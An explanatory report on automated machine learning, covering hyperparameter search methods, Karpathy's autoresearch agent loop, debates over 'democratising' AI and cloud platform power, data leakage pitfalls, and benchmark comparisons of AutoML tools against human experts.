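# Automated machine learning: what tuning tools do to the expertise, access and jobs behind AI models

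## What hyperparameters are and what is claimed for automating their choice

Automated machine learning (AutoML) is software that makes choices a machine-learning specialist would otherwise make by hand. The narrow form picks the settings of a learning program. Broader versions also pick the program, prepare the data and deliver a finished model. The software trains a model with one choice of settings, scores it, tries other choices, and keeps whichever scored best. Much of the early work was meant for scientists and small firms that had data and a question but no training in the field. People disagree about whether the tools help these users, how they affect specialists, and how far they strengthen the companies that own the computers.

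### Models, settings and scores

In this report, a model is a mathematical function that turns an input into a prediction, such as a photograph into the name of an animal. The function contains adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Training adjusts these until the predictions fit a set of examples with known answers. Hyperparameters are set before training and are not changed by it. They include the number of layers in a neural network and the learning rate, which controls how much the weights change at each correction.

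A small experiment shows how much the learning rate can matter. In *Handwritten Digits Recognition using Deep Convolutional Neural Network*, Mahmoud (2013) trained a six-layer network on 2,000 images of handwritten digits for 20 rounds and measured its accuracy on another 1,000. The network and data stayed the same while the learning rate varied. At a rate of 0.0001, the network classified 96.5% of the test images correctly. At 0.01, accuracy fell after the fourth round and stayed at 10% from the seventh, no better than guessing among ten digits, because the corrections were too large for the network to settle on a good solution. At 0.00001, the network learned slowly. It reached about 95% accuracy, and raising the number of rounds to 50 added only half a percentage point.

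Mahmoud then changed two more settings and reached 97.3%. That figure is probably a little too high, because Mahmoud compared all the settings on the same 1,000 images, and anyone who tries many settings and keeps the best is partly selecting for luck. Careful practitioners therefore divide their data into three sets. The model learns its weights from the training set. Practitioners then choose between settings by the validation score, which is the model's score on a validation set not used in training. They use the test set only after they have chosen the settings, so the test score is a fair estimate of how the model will do on new cases. Mahmoud used the "testing" images to choose settings, which makes 97.3% a validation score.

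Franceschi, Donini and colleagues (2024), in *Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning*, state the task in general form. Write λ for one choice of hyperparameters, Λ for all the choices a tool may try, A for the learning algorithm, D for the training set, V for the validation set and M for the measure of error. The task is then to find the λ in Λ that minimises

f(λ) = M(A(D, λ), V).

Λ is the search space. Each computation of f, called a trial, means training a whole model and scoring it. The search budget is the time, computing power or number of trials that the user allows. Budgets matter because trials are slow. Franceschi and colleagues give the example of a standard 50-layer image network that takes more than two hours to train on a rented Amazon machine, and a search may need dozens of such runs. The processing power used, or compute, is usually measured in GPU-hours, the hours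 of work by one graphics processor.

Training cannot set every hyperparameter along with the weights, because some exist to limit how closely a model fits its training data. For example, a penalty on complicated models is meant to keep them from memorising their examples. Training would always reduce this penalty to its lowest permitted value, since the penalty can only worsen the fit to the training data. Such hyperparameters have to be chosen using data that was not used in training.

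Good tuning can make a simple model nearly as accurate as a more advanced one. Franceschi and colleagues recount a 2015 experiment in which models classified product reviews as positive or negative. Logistic regression, an old and simple method, scored 91.56% after thorough tuning, while two neural networks of a type that was then leading the field scored 91.58% and 92.22%. This success came partly from the experimenters' decision to let the search choose how to process the text (which word sequences to count, whether to drop common words), where others had fixed these choices in advance.

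### Where tuning falls in a project

Tuning is one step among many. Suppose a clinic wants to predict which patients will miss their appointments, from tabular data, that is, data in rows and columns as in a spreadsheet. The project runs roughly like this:

1. Frame the problem: decide what to predict, what the clinic will do with the prediction, and what each kind of mistake costs.
2. Collect the data.
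3. Clean the data: correct errors, fill gaps, remove duplicate patients.
4. Build features, the columns from which the model will predict, such as the number of days between booking and appointment.
5. Choose a learning algorithm.
6. Tune its hyperparameters. AutoML in the narrow sense covers this step, and most tools also cover the one before it.
7. Evaluate the result on the test set and examine where it fails.
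8. Deploy the model in the booking system.
9. Monitor it, since patients and booking habits change.

An error early in the list can spoil every later step. If the spreadsheet has a column for the fee that the clinic charges after a missed appointment, a model can identify missed appointments from that column alone. It will score very well in development but be useless in practice, because the clinic will not yet have charged the fee when the prediction is needed. This problem is called leakage, and it occurs when a model is trained on information that will not be available in use. A validation set that contains the same column will not reveal it.

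The ambition to automate extends well beyond tuning. Ghahramani (2019), in *AutoML Book Foreword*, wanted to automate the entire pipeline, including data collection, cleaning, feature selection, the discovery and criticism of models, hyperparameter optimisation, and monitoring. Ghahramani added that in practice people would probably want to semi-automate most of these steps and gradually remove the human. The list omits deciding what to predict, although an AutoML textbook published by Manning makes framing the problem the first step of its pipeline.

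### From hand tuning to coding agents

Automated tuning has statistical roots in work from 1951 on designing experiments efficiently, but around 2012 most people still tuned by hand or tried every combination on a preset grid. Franceschi and colleagues date the change to two results from that year. One showed that trying settings at random was a sensible baseline for judging both methods. The other used Bayesian optimisation, which uses earlier trials to predict which settings to try next, and cut an image classifier's test error by 3% compared with settings found by a human expert.

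*Auto-WEKA* (Thornton, Hutter and colleagues, 2012) extended automation to the choice of algorithm. WEKA is a free collection of machine-learning programs, and its users had to choose among 39 classification algorithms before they could tune anything. According to the paper, many chose by reputation or intuition and left the settings at their defaults. Auto-WEKA treats the choice of algorithm as another hyperparameter, so one search can both pick an algorithm and tune the settings that apply to it. On 21 datasets it often produced much better classifiers than standard methods of selection and tuning. Feurer and colleagues (2015), in *Efficient and Robust Automated Machine Learning*, built a similar tool, auto-sklearn, for another popular free library, tested it on more than 100 datasets and won the first phase of an international AutoML competition.

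By 2017 researchers were also automating the design of neural networks. In neural architecture search, a program proposes the structure of a network, trains it, and uses its score to propose a better one. Google put this technique into a commercial cloud service in January 2018. Coding agents are large language models that write and run code in a loop. They can rewrite the data preparation or the training program, whereas the older tools choose among options that somebody has listed.

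The meaning of "AutoML" broadened as the products did. Crisan and Fiore-Gartland (2021) note in *Fits and Starts* that the term first referred to removing people from tuning and model selection, and that writers later applied it to data preparation and much else. A result about one kind of AutoML may therefore have little bearing on another.

### Three claims about what automation does

The claim that automation widens access starts from a shortage of experts. Thornton and colleagues observed that users were increasingly "non-experts who require off-the-shelf solutions". Hutter, Kotthoff and Vanschoren (2019), in *AutoML Book Preface*, wrote that the user provides data and the system determines the best approach, so "customized state-of-the-art machine learning is at everyone's fingertips". They added that such systems already rival and sometimes beat human experts. If that holds generally,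 a novice with the tool loses nothing by not having an expert. The preface to the Manning textbook names physicians, civil engineers and small business owners among the intended users, and compares the goal to what Microsoft Office did for documents.

Google made the commercial case for automation in *Cloud AutoML*, its announcement of the 2018 service. It said that only a handful of businesses had the talent and budget to benefit fully from machine learning, and that even those with engineers faced a slow, complicated process for each custom model. Google already rented out ready-made models for common tasks, but these could not learn a customer's own categories. With the new service, according to the announcement, a customer could upload labelled images through a drag-and-drop page and have a simple model in minutes, or one fit for production in as little as a day. Google said this would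 make experts more productive and help "less-skilled engineers build powerful AI systems they previously only dreamed of".

The announcement offered little evidence for the last part. Google compared the service with generic ready-made models on public image collections, not with models that specialists had built for the same job. The customers it quoted also had expertise of their own. The speaker for the retailer Urban Outfitters was a data scientist, and the Zoological Society of London, which hoped to automate the tagging of millions of wildlife photographs, had its own technology unit and was working closely with Google's team. Google treated two goals as one, though a tool can achieve either without the other. *AutoML to Date and Beyond* (2020) distinguishes making data scientists more efficient from enabling experts in other subjects to use machine learning directly.

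Critics of the large technology companies accept that such services are easy to use but object to the power they give the companies. Vanian (2018), who covered the launch of Cloud AutoML for *Fortune*, described it as part of Google's push to compete with Amazon and Microsoft in selling cloud computing. Luitse (2024), in *Platform power in AI*, argues that the ease of use is itself a source of power. Cloud AutoML hides the stages of model-building behind a simple interface, and customers end up in "plug-and-play environments that fully rely on the cloud", with little ability to inspect their models or move them elsewhere. Luchs, in *AI for All?*, argues that the companies are "appropriating" the language of open and community-led technology "for their expansion strategies". Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, a research nonprofit, says of AI as a whole that a couple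 of firms are poised to "consolidate power through AI rather than democratize it". In its strongest form, this argument applies even when the tools work well, because customers then build more on them and find it harder to leave.

Some AutoML researchers share part of the worry. Hutter, Kotthoff and Vanschoren wrote that open-source systems are much better for democratising machine learning than "proprietary paid black-box services". Several of the best-known products fit that description.

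Researchers in human-computer interaction, who study how people work with software, claim instead that the need for expertise moves to other steps. Crisan and Fiore-Gartland interviewed people in organisations of many sizes and concluded that using AutoML in real settings "requires considerable human effort". *Assessing the Use of AutoML for Data-Driven Software Engineering* (2023) calls the name "a misnomer" because the tools deliver the promised automation only at the model analysis stage. Even the search depends on somebody deciding what goes into the search space, and *A Multivocal Literature Review on the Benefits and Limitations* (2024) reports that designing a good one takes substantial expertise.

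The clinic's fee column shows why this problem could remain even in finished software. A search improves whatever score it is given, so with leaky data it will favour the models that exploit the leak best, and the user will see an excellent score. Somebody who knows how the clinic records its fees has to notice the leak, and skill at tuning doesn't help with that. Whether coding agents can notice it is an important empirical question, because they can inspect the data, while a conventional search only uses it to train and score models.

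The groups holding these views overlap. Holger Hoos co-authored both Auto-WEKA and *Automating Data Science* (De Bie, De Raedt and colleagues, 2021), which holds that automation aims to help and change the work of data scientists, "not to replace them", and that open-ended tasks that depend on context still require people.

### What "democratising" AI can mean

Much of the disagreement between promoters and critics is over the word "democratisation". *Understanding "Democratization" in NLP and ML Research* (2024) examined how research papers on language processing and machine learning use the word. Of the papers that had democratisation as an explicit theme, 59% did not state how it would be achieved and 75% did not state its goal. When papers did give a goal, it was mainly wider access and use, particularly by people without expertise.

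*Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes four meanings of the phrase. Democratising use means letting more people use AI products, for example through a free chatbot. Democratising development means letting more people help design and build AI. Democratising profits means spreading the money that AI earns, for example through taxes or binding pledges by companies to give away windfalls. Democratising governance means giving the people whom AI affects influence over decisions about it, including the decision to restrict it. The paper lists the no-code tools of Microsoft, Google, Amazon and the software company H2O as one way to democratise development, alongside sharing models, providing compute, coordinating volunteers and teaching.

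A small charity that would once have had to hire a contractor to build a classifier for wildlife photographs might now train one itself with one of these services. This widens the group of organisations that can develop models, but not the group of people who use them, because the same wardens would have sorted the same photographs with the contractor's classifier. The charity pays the provider a fee, receives no share of its earnings, and gains no say over what the provider builds next, what it charges or whom it serves. A free tool on the charity's own computer would remove the fee, but it wouldn't give the charity any more influence over how AI is governed.

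Seger and colleagues warn against treating the word as a synonym for "good". They argue that wider access can do harm as well as good, and that a speaker who only means that more people can use something should say "broad accessibility". Under this distinction, Google's claim that its service lets more firms build models is compatible with Luitse's claim that the same service gives Google more control over how they build them.

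## How the search methods work and what they leave to the user

An expert who tunes a model by hand knows roughly which hyperparameters matter and which values are plausible. The expert also judges what to try after each trial and whether a run that has started badly is worth finishing. Search methods automate these judgements to varying degrees, and the simplest automate very few of them.

Hand tuning needs no extra software and lets people follow their hunches, as Franceschi and colleagues note. But a novice has few useful hunches, and another person can rarely retrace the steps that led to the final settings. Bergstra and Bengio (2012), in *Random Search for Hyper-Parameter Optimization*, considered this lack of reproducibility a problem for non-expert users as well as for science.

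### Grid search and random search

In grid search, the user lists a few values for each hyperparameter and the software tries every combination. This saves labour, but the user still needs to know which values to list. The number of trials also multiplies with each hyperparameter added. Five values for each of six hyperparameters make 5⁶ = 15,625 combinations. At two hours per trial, one machine would need more than three and a half years.

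In random search, the user sets only a range for each hyperparameter, and the tool draws every value at random from its range. Bergstra and Bengio showed that this usually beats a grid because, in most problems, only a few hyperparameters affect the score much. Suppose the learning rate matters, another setting doesn't, and the user can run nine trials. A three-by-three grid tests only three learning rates, three times each, while nine random trials test nine. Random search also doesn't require the user to know which settings matter. An expert who knew this beforehand could design a better grid, but Bergstra and Bengio found that the settings that matter differ from one dataset to the next, even when the datasets are fairly similar.

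They also compared random search with the work of other experienced researchers, who had tuned deep belief networks, an early type of deep neural network, by a careful mixture of hand tuning and grid search. Purely random search over the same 32 hyperparameters, which learns nothing from its own trials, did equally well on four of seven datasets, better on one and worse on two.

A short calculation shows how many random trials a user needs. Call one complete choice of hyperparameters a candidate, and call the best 5% of candidates in the search space good. A single random trial misses the good ones with probability 0.95. The trials are independent, so the probability that all n of them miss is 0.95ⁿ, and the probability that at least one hits is

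P = 1 − 0.95ⁿ.

For n = 60 this is 1 − 0.046, or about 95%. The formula does not include the number of hyperparameters, so 60 trials are enough whether the model has two or twenty.

The result may still be poor, because "the best 5%" are ranked only against other candidates in the search space the user supplied. Mahmoud's digit network learned well at a learning rate of 0.0001 and collapsed at 0.01. If a user searched only rates of 0.01 and above, the best 5% of candidates would probably be as useless as the rest.

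Good candidates may also make up far less than 5% of the space. Franceschi and colleagues consider a case where several hyperparameters must each fall in a particular half of their range. With three hyperparameters, one candidate in eight is good, and 23 trials give a 95% chance of finding one. By the same formula, with ten, only one candidate in 1,024 is good, and the user needs more than 3,000 trials for the same chance.

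The scale used to sample a range also matters. If the software draws learning rates evenly between 0.00001 and 0.1, about 90% of the draws are above 0.01. Practitioners have learned to use a logarithmic scale, which gives each factor of ten an equal share, so only a quarter of the draws are above 0.01. A tool can use this scale by default, but someone with experience has to set that default.

Random draws also leave gaps. Splitting the ranges of two hyperparameters in half divides the search space into quarters. Four grid trials can cover all the quarters, but four random trials do so only about 9% of the time. Quasi-random methods spread their draws more evenly, and in an experiment that Franceschi and colleagues cite, they consistently outperformed plain random search on a series of deep-learning tasks.

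### Learning from earlier trials

Random search does not use the scores it has already collected. An expert would look at them before choosing the next trial, and Bayesian optimisation automates this step. It begins with a few trials, often random ones, and fits a surrogate model to the results. This is a statistical model that takes little compute to run and predicts the error of untried candidates. In the classic version it is a Gaussian process, which gives each untried candidate a predicted error μ and a standard deviation σ that expresses the uncertainty. σ is small near candidates that the software has already tried and large far from them.

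The software then needs a rule for choosing the next trial. If it always took the lowest predicted error, it would keep refining the first decent candidate it found. If it always took the most uncertain candidate, it would spend most of its trials on bad ones. A common compromise is expected improvement, the average amount by which a candidate would beat the best result so far, where a failure to beat it counts as zero. For a search that minimises error, write f* for the lowest error so far. Then

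EI = (f* − μ)Φ(z) + σφ(z), with z = (f* − μ)/σ.

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, which is also the probability that the candidate beats f*, and φ(z) is the height of the normal curve at z. The first term grows as the predicted error falls, and the second grows with the uncertainty.

Suppose that the lowest error so far is 0.20 and the choice is between two candidates.

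| | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted error μ | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| Uncertainty σ | 0.005 | 0.05 |
| z | 2 | −0.2 |
| Chance of beating 0.20 | 98% | 42% |
| Expected improvement | 0.010 | 0.015 |

For A, the formula gives 0.01 × 0.977 + 0.005 × 0.054, or about 0.010. For B, it gives −0.01 × 0.421 + 0.05 × 0.391, or about 0.015. The software therefore tries B, even though B is more likely than not to be worse than the current best. A is almost certain to help, but only by about 0.01, while B might bring the error down to 0.15 or lower. Under an older rule, based only on the probability of an improvement, the software would have picked A. After the trial, the software updates the surrogate with B's real error and repeats the calculation.

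Automated tuning helps specialists as well as novices. Franceschi and colleagues recount that Bayesian optimisation tuned AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and raised its win rate in self-play games from 50% to 66.5%. AlphaGo's developers were among the leading experts in the field, but the software found better settings than they had.

Bayesian optimization with a Gaussian process becomes impractical after a few thousand trials, because the computation needed to fit the process grows with the cube of the number of trials. In its basic form, it also runs one trial at a time because each choice depends on the previous result, whereas random search can use a hundred machines at once. Someone must also choose the form of the surrogate model and the number of initial trials. Tools supply defaults for both, and a user who cannot judge the defaults has to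 trust the people who set them.

The tree-structured Parzen estimator (TPE) learns from earlier trials by separating the best-scoring ones, say the top 15%, from the rest. It estimates how densely each group covers the search space, then proposes a candidate from a region where good trials are common and bad ones are rare. If most of the good trials used learning rates near 0.0001 and few of the bad ones did, TPE will propose more rates near 0.0001.

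CMA-ES, short for covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy, draws candidates from a bell-shaped probability distribution over the search space. *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues, 2026) describes this distribution by three quantities: its centre, its overall width, and a covariance matrix that records which settings should change together. After each round of trials, the centre shifts towards the candidates that scored well and the distribution changes shape. For instance, if large batches of training examples work well only with high learning rates, the distribution stretches in the direction where both increase.

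These methods can learn which candidates to avoid as well as which to prefer. When Ferreira and colleagues tuned a small language model, trials crashed if they needed more memory than the graphics processor had. Random search lost 56% of its trials this way. CMA-ES lost 16% and TPE 11%, although neither was given the memory limit. A person with experience of the hardware would have known from the start roughly which sizes to avoid.

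### Stopping bad trials early

Practitioners rarely wait for a bad run to finish. They check the score after a few rounds of training, or try an idea on part of the data first. Successive halving does this systematically. It trains many candidates briefly, keeps the best fraction, trains those for longer, and repeats. The version below keeps the best third each time. An epoch is one pass through the training data.

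| Round | Candidates | Epochs each | Total epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81 | 1 | 81 |
| 2 | 27 | 3 | 81 |
| 3 | 9 | 9 | 81 |
| 4 | 3 | 27 | 81 |
| 5 | 1 | 81 | 81 |

The whole search takes 405 epochs. Training all 81 candidates for 81 epochs each would take 6,561, about sixteen times as many. In the table, every round starts training from scratch. If the software can pause a model and resume it later, the search takes 297 epochs.

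The saving depends on early scores predicting final ones fairly well, and Franceschi and colleagues warn that early scores are not entirely reliable. At its lowest learning rate, Mahmoud's network would have looked like a failure after one epoch, although it did well in the end. An expert who knows that training starts slowly at low learning rates would allow for this, but successive halving doesn't unless the user chooses a longer first round.

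Hyperband spares the user that choice by running successive halving several times with different first rounds. One group starts with 81 candidates at one epoch each, another with fewer candidates at three epochs, and so on, up to a small group that trains in full from the start. The five groups in this example use about 405 epochs each, or roughly 2,000 in total, which is still less than a third of the 6,561 needed to train all 81 candidates in full. Candidates that improve slowly at first have a chance in the later groups. Hyperband picks its candidates at random, but later tools combine its early stopping with Bayesian optimisation.

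### Choosing the algorithm, reusing old results and combining models

The methods so far assume that the user has already picked a learning algorithm. Auto-WEKA's joint search does not. If the available algorithms are A₁ to Aₖ and Λⱼ is the search space of algorithm Aⱼ, the task is to choose j and λ together, so as to minimise

M(Aⱼ(D, λ), V), with λ in Λⱼ.

When a search chooses the type of model as well as its settings, most hyperparameters apply to only some of the candidates. The number of units in a network's third layer, for example, is irrelevant to a two-layer network or a logistic regression. This is a problem for Gaussian processes, which need a measure of how similar two candidates are, because it is hard to define one between a neural network and a decision tree. TPE and surrogates built from decision trees handle these search spaces more easily.

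Experts also remember what worked before. Someone who has built fifty models on small medical tables will start the next one with settings that did well on the others. Auto-sklearn imitates this by keeping a record of good settings for earlier datasets. It measures simple properties of the new dataset, such as the numbers of rows and columns, and begins its search with settings that worked on the most similar datasets in the record. This helps most when the new problem resembles something in the record. Otherwise, the search starts from less useful settings.

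Auto-sklearn also combines several models that the search would otherwise discard into an ensemble, which predicts by a weighted vote. Suppose three models are each wrong on 20% of cases and their errors are unrelated. A majority vote is wrong only when at least two of them are wrong, which has probability 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104. The error falls from 20% to about 10% with no new training. Real models tend to fail on the same difficult cases, so the actual gain is smaller. The user also has several models to store, run and explain.

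### Coding agents

Coding agents can try changes that aren't on a preset list of options. Andrej Karpathy, a founding employee of OpenAI who later led AI at Tesla, released a small public example called *autoresearch* in March (Karpathy, 2026).

Three files make up the core of the project. `prepare.py` holds the data preparation and the code that computes the score, and the agent may not change it. `train.py` holds the whole training program, including the structure of a small language model, its hyperparameters and the procedure that adjusts its weights. The agent may rewrite any of this. `program.md` contains instructions in ordinary English, which a person writes. The search then runs as a loop:

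1. The agent reads the instructions, the code and the record of earlier trials, and makes a change to `train.py`.
2. The new program trains a model for five minutes.
3. The scoring code measures how well the model predicts text from outside the training data, in bits per byte. Lower is better.
4. If the score has improved, the agent keeps the change and builds on it. Otherwise it goes back to the previous version.

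Every trial gets five minutes, so even very different changes can be compared. A larger model is an improvement only if it learns more in the same time. The limit also allows about twelve trials an hour, or roughly a hundred overnight. Karpathy acknowledges that the search finds the best model for one machine and one time limit, so people with different hardware cannot compare their results.

Karpathy used the loop on nanochat, his program for training small language models. In *nanochat*, Karpathy (2025) had described testing changes by hand. He would edit the code, train a 12-layer model for about five minutes, and see whether the change helped. The agent did the same for two days without stopping. According to Kahn (2026), in *‘The Karpathy Loop’*, it ran 700 experiments and found 20 improvements. Karpathy then applied all 20 to a larger model, and it trained 11% faster.

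That figure refers to the time nanochat needs to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, on a machine with eight graphics processors. *How Autoresearch will change Small Language Models adoption* (Schmid, 2026) reports that the time fell from 2.02 to 1.80 hours. The agent had worked on a 12-layer model, and its changes carried over to a 24-layer one. Some were ordinary tuning, such as better values for the rate at which weights shrink during training. Others corrected oversights. Karpathy had left a multiplier out of the attention mechanism, the part of the model that relates words to each other, so the mechanism spread its attention too thinly.

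There is some reason to think the gain was more than luck. With 700 trials scored on the same validation text, a few changes will look good by chance. But the agent was minimising bits per byte, and a model twice as deep also improved on the GPT-2 target, which is a score on a separate collection of language tests. Still, this was one run by one expert on his own code, and Schmid points out that it was not a controlled study. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, lists it among anecdotes about what agents can contribute.

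The 2.02-hour record on the same leaderboard, from which the agent started, dates from 4 March. Karpathy and a contributor reached it by switching to a different collection of training text, which cut the time by 27%, from 2.76 hours. That single human decision saved more than twice as large a share of the time as the agent's 20 improvements did. The agent could not have made it, because in autoresearch the data are set in the file that the agent may not edit.

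Critics told Karpathy that he had just rediscovered AutoML. Kahn quotes his reply that the older neural architecture search was "totally useless by comparison", because his agent writes arbitrary code and can look things up on the internet. In the Hacker News thread *Scaling Karpathy's Autoresearch* (hopechong, 2026), Karpathy conceded that without more specific instructions the agent seems to default to something like hyperparameter tuning. Another participant replied that Bayesian optimisation would have found most of the changes much faster "if properly parameterized".

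Bayesian optimisation can vary the batch size and the learning rate only after somebody lists them as things to vary. Any practitioner would list those two, and when Ferreira and colleagues confined agents to a fixed list of hyperparameters, the conventional methods did better than the agents. But the multiplier was missing from the code and had no range to search, so a conventional tool could have found it only if a person had already suspected it was missing.

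The agent still benefited from an expert's direction. In a second round, Karpathy changed `program.md` to tell the agent to look for ideas in a related project, modded-nanoGPT. The agent did more tuning but also added new pieces of architecture, some of which helped, and the time fell again, from 1.80 to 1.65 hours. The extra instruction was about a sentence long, but it drew on Karpathy's knowledge of which of many projects was worth copying.

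Participants in the same thread criticized the search as greedy, because the agent keeps whatever helps immediately and may never try two changes that only help together. Its five-minute runs may also favor changes that speed up early learning but leave the model worse off after a long run. Successive halving has the same problem with models that start slowly. One suggestion, taken from older work on hyperparameter search, was to extrapolate each model's learning curve and occasionally give discarded candidates more time.

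It is harder to tell whether such agents let people without training build good models. Schmid opens by asking what would happen if anyone could optimise a model overnight "without any ML experience". His example is Tobi Lütke, the head of the software company Shopify, who told an agent to adapt autoresearch to one of his projects and went to bed. Eight hours and 37 experiments later, he had a model that scored 19% higher than a predecessor twice its size. But Lütke already had a working project, training data and a score worth improving. The example shows that one technically confident person could skip the tuning. Most people without a machine-learning background would have more to arrange before they could start.

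### What the user still decides

In autoresearch, the file structure shows which decisions the search leaves to people. The same decisions are easier to overlook in a commercial tool with a graphical interface, because the tool often supplies a default. The clinic that wants to predict missed appointments has to make all of these decisions.

The clinic first has to decide whether to predict which patients will miss their appointments or which would come if somebody phoned them the day before. The answers may differ a good deal, since some people will miss the appointment whatever the clinic does. A search can improve the answer to either question, but it can't determine which one the clinic should ask. The choice also determines what data the clinic needs: to learn whom a phone call helps, it needs records of past calls, and a search can't supply them if nobody kept any.

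The user also has to choose the metric. Suppose that patients miss 10% of appointments. A model that predicts that everyone will come is right 90% of the time, and a search that maximises accuracy may settle on something close to it. One kind of mistake leaves an empty slot, and the other puts two patients in the same slot. The clinic needs a score that reflects how bad each one is, which only the clinic can judge. Some aims are hard to put into a score. According to The Decoder, Karpathy says that "anything that feels softer is, like, worse", and he doesn't expect the recent gains on easily checked tasks to carry over smoothly to such areas.

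Defining the search space takes more expertise than it appears to, even when software helps. Ferreira and colleagues wrote a program that read Karpathy's training code and extracted 14 hyperparameters automatically. They still set the ranges by hand (4 to 24 for the number of layers, for example), which they say took some knowledge of the field. Karpathy had already named these 14 hyperparameters in his code as ones people might want to change, so an expert had in effect made the list.

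The search budget affects how far the user can trust the result, as well as how much the search costs. More trials find better candidates, but also more candidates that score well only by chance. Franceschi and colleagues describe the practical aim as a sufficient improvement over some reference point, such as the default settings, within the user's budget, which leaves someone to decide how much improvement is sufficient.

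### How a search rewards leakage

The last decision is how to split the data into training, validation and test sets. Many tools split it at random, row by row, which in the clinic's case can defeat the purpose of the search.

Suppose the clinic wants predictions for people booking for the first time. Its records contain many appointments per patient, along with a patient number. A row-by-row split puts most patients in both the training set and the validation set. Suppose 90% of the validation rows belong to patients who also appear in the training set, and there are two candidate models, with invented but plausible error rates. One learns general patterns, such as that long waits lead to missed appointments, and is wrong 20% of the time for all patients. The other memorises the habits of individual patients, and is wrong 5% of the time for patients in the training set and 30% of the time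 for new ones.

On the validation set, the memorising candidate has an error of 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 30% = 7.5%. The general candidate has an error of 20%, so the search picks the memorising one. In use, every patient is new, so the clinic gets an error of 30% when it could have had 20%. Testing on data from the same row-by-row split won't reveal the problem, because the memorising candidate's error there will also be about 7.5%.

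A more thorough search makes this worse. Suppose one candidate in twenty memorises patients. A user who picks one at random has a 5% chance of choosing one that does. By the formula for random search, 60 trials have about a 95% chance of including at least one, and its score will put it at the top. Bayesian optimisation would also direct later trials towards similar candidates.

Once somebody has noticed the problem, it is easily fixed by keeping all of a patient's appointments in the same set. The memoriser then scores 30% in validation and the general candidate wins. But the right split depends on how the clinic plans to use the model. If the clinic wanted predictions only for its existing patients, their past habits would be legitimate evidence, and the memoriser would be the better model. The table of appointments is identical in both cases, so a program cannot work out the correct split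 from the table alone and has to be told the intended use.

Coding agents have the same problem. Schmid warns that if the metric leaks, the model "looks better on paper and fails in production", and he advises keeping the evaluation data entirely out of the agent's reach. That prevents the agent from training on the answers, but it would not help the clinic, whose evaluation data were flawed before the agent began.

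Users can also make results look better than they are through choices made outside the tool. Sauer, Boulesteix and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond algorithm hyperparameters*, draw attention to preprocessing, the steps that prepare data for the learning algorithm, such as filling in missing values or choosing which columns to keep. These steps involve choices that affect the score, so they have hyperparameters too. Applied researchers often try several options informally, without realising that this is a form of tuning. Someone might run an AutoML tool, look at the test score, drop a few odd-looking rows, run the tool again and keep the better result. The tool may have handled its own test set correctly each time, but the user has still selected on the test score, so the published figure will be too optimistic.

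Some preprocessing also passes information between the training and test sets. If a researcher fills in missing ages with the average age of all patients before splitting the data, the filled-in values in the training set partly reflect the test patients. The effect is often small, but the correct procedure is to compute the average from the training set alone and apply it unchanged to new cases. Sauer and colleagues add that putting such steps inside an automated search usually takes advanced programming skills, which many applied users don't have.

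Audits of published research suggest that evaluation errors are common. Sauer and colleagues cite several, including a 2023 study of leakage by Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, as evidence that the claimed performance of many prediction models is considerably exaggerated. They attribute the earlier enthusiasm for such models partly to user-friendly software that lets people build them without much expertise. These findings do not establish that AutoML users make more of these errors than people who write their own code. Sauer and colleagues think that the crudest mistake, evaluating a model on the same cases it learned from, is largely confined to beginners. A tool that splits the data automatically will prevent it. Experienced researchers can also miss subtler errors, such as the clinic's repeated patients, and an automatic row-by-row split would introduce that error without any action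 by the user.

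## Benchmarks: automated systems against models built by experts

Researchers usually compare automated tools with experts on a benchmark, which is a fixed dataset with a fixed metric. Every competitor gets the same training data, and the organisers score the predictions on test cases whose answers they have kept back. The comparison is fair because someone has already made most of the decisions that a search leaves to the user, including how to frame the problem, what data to collect and which metric to use. For the clinic, a benchmark would start after someone had deleted the fee column and put all of each patient's appointments in the same set. Competitors mostly choose the model and its settings, which is the work that AutoML tools automate, so tools that can't match experts on a benchmark are unlikely to match them elsewhere.

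### Two contests and 475,000 runs

Zöller and Huber (2019), in *Benchmark and Survey of Automated Machine Learning Frameworks*, tested six AutoML tools on 73 datasets and then on two finished contests from Kaggle, a website where companies post prediction problems and people compete to solve them. The contests involved sorting a retailer's products into categories and identifying dissatisfied customers of the bank Santander. Each tool had one hour. H2O AutoML, a free program, did best in both contests.

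| Contest | Measure | Best human entry | H2O | Human entries that beat H2O |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Otto (products) | Log loss, lower is better | 0.381 | 0.496 | 38% |
| Santander (customers) | AUC, higher is better | 0.845 | 0.838 | 53% |

Log loss penalises a model for giving a low probability to the correct answer. AUC is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen positive case, here a dissatisfied customer, above a randomly chosen negative one.

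The leading experts clearly won both contests, but H2O finished near the middle of a Kaggle field that ranged from students to professionals. The gap on Santander was also small in absolute terms. Given 1,000 pairs of one dissatisfied and one satisfied customer, the best human entry would rank about seven more pairs correctly than H2O. The other five tools did worse, and one scored below 85% of the human entries on Otto.

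Zöller and Huber also found that entrants took an average of 8.57 hours to refine their first version until it beat the best tool, not counting the time spent building that first version. An hour of computing therefore replaced at least a day of skilled work for anyone willing to accept a middling model. Zöller and Huber warn that two datasets give only limited grounds for generalising.

A year later, *Demystifying a Dark Art* (Lee, 2020) studied how people build models outside contests. Lee analysed 475,297 runs by 295 users of OpenML, a public website where people upload datasets and the results of their modelling runs. Lee grouped each user's successive attempts at a task into a sequence, then sorted the sequences by timing. Many attempts at short, regular intervals suggest a script, while irregular gaps of many minutes suggest a person. This gave 2,181 manual sequences, 208 automated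 and 168 mixed.

From first attempt to best, the manual sequences improved AUC by 6.6% on average and the automated ones by 7.1%, a difference that could easily be chance. But the automated sequences reached a best AUC about 3% higher on the same tasks. Lee attributes this to their wider search. Since the gains were similar, the higher final AUC also suggests that the people who wrote scripts started with better models, in which case some of the advantage came from their own skill.

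The sequences of attempts made by hand were less than 0.2% as long as the scripted ones. People working by hand made about one more attempt after reaching their best score, while the scripts made 1,026 more. In 45% of manual runs the user switched to another type of model, whereas 93% of automated runs only changed hyperparameters. The scripts were mostly simple loops that users had written themselves, so the results apply more to brute-force search than to AutoML products, which also choose between models.

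### Tabular data after 2019

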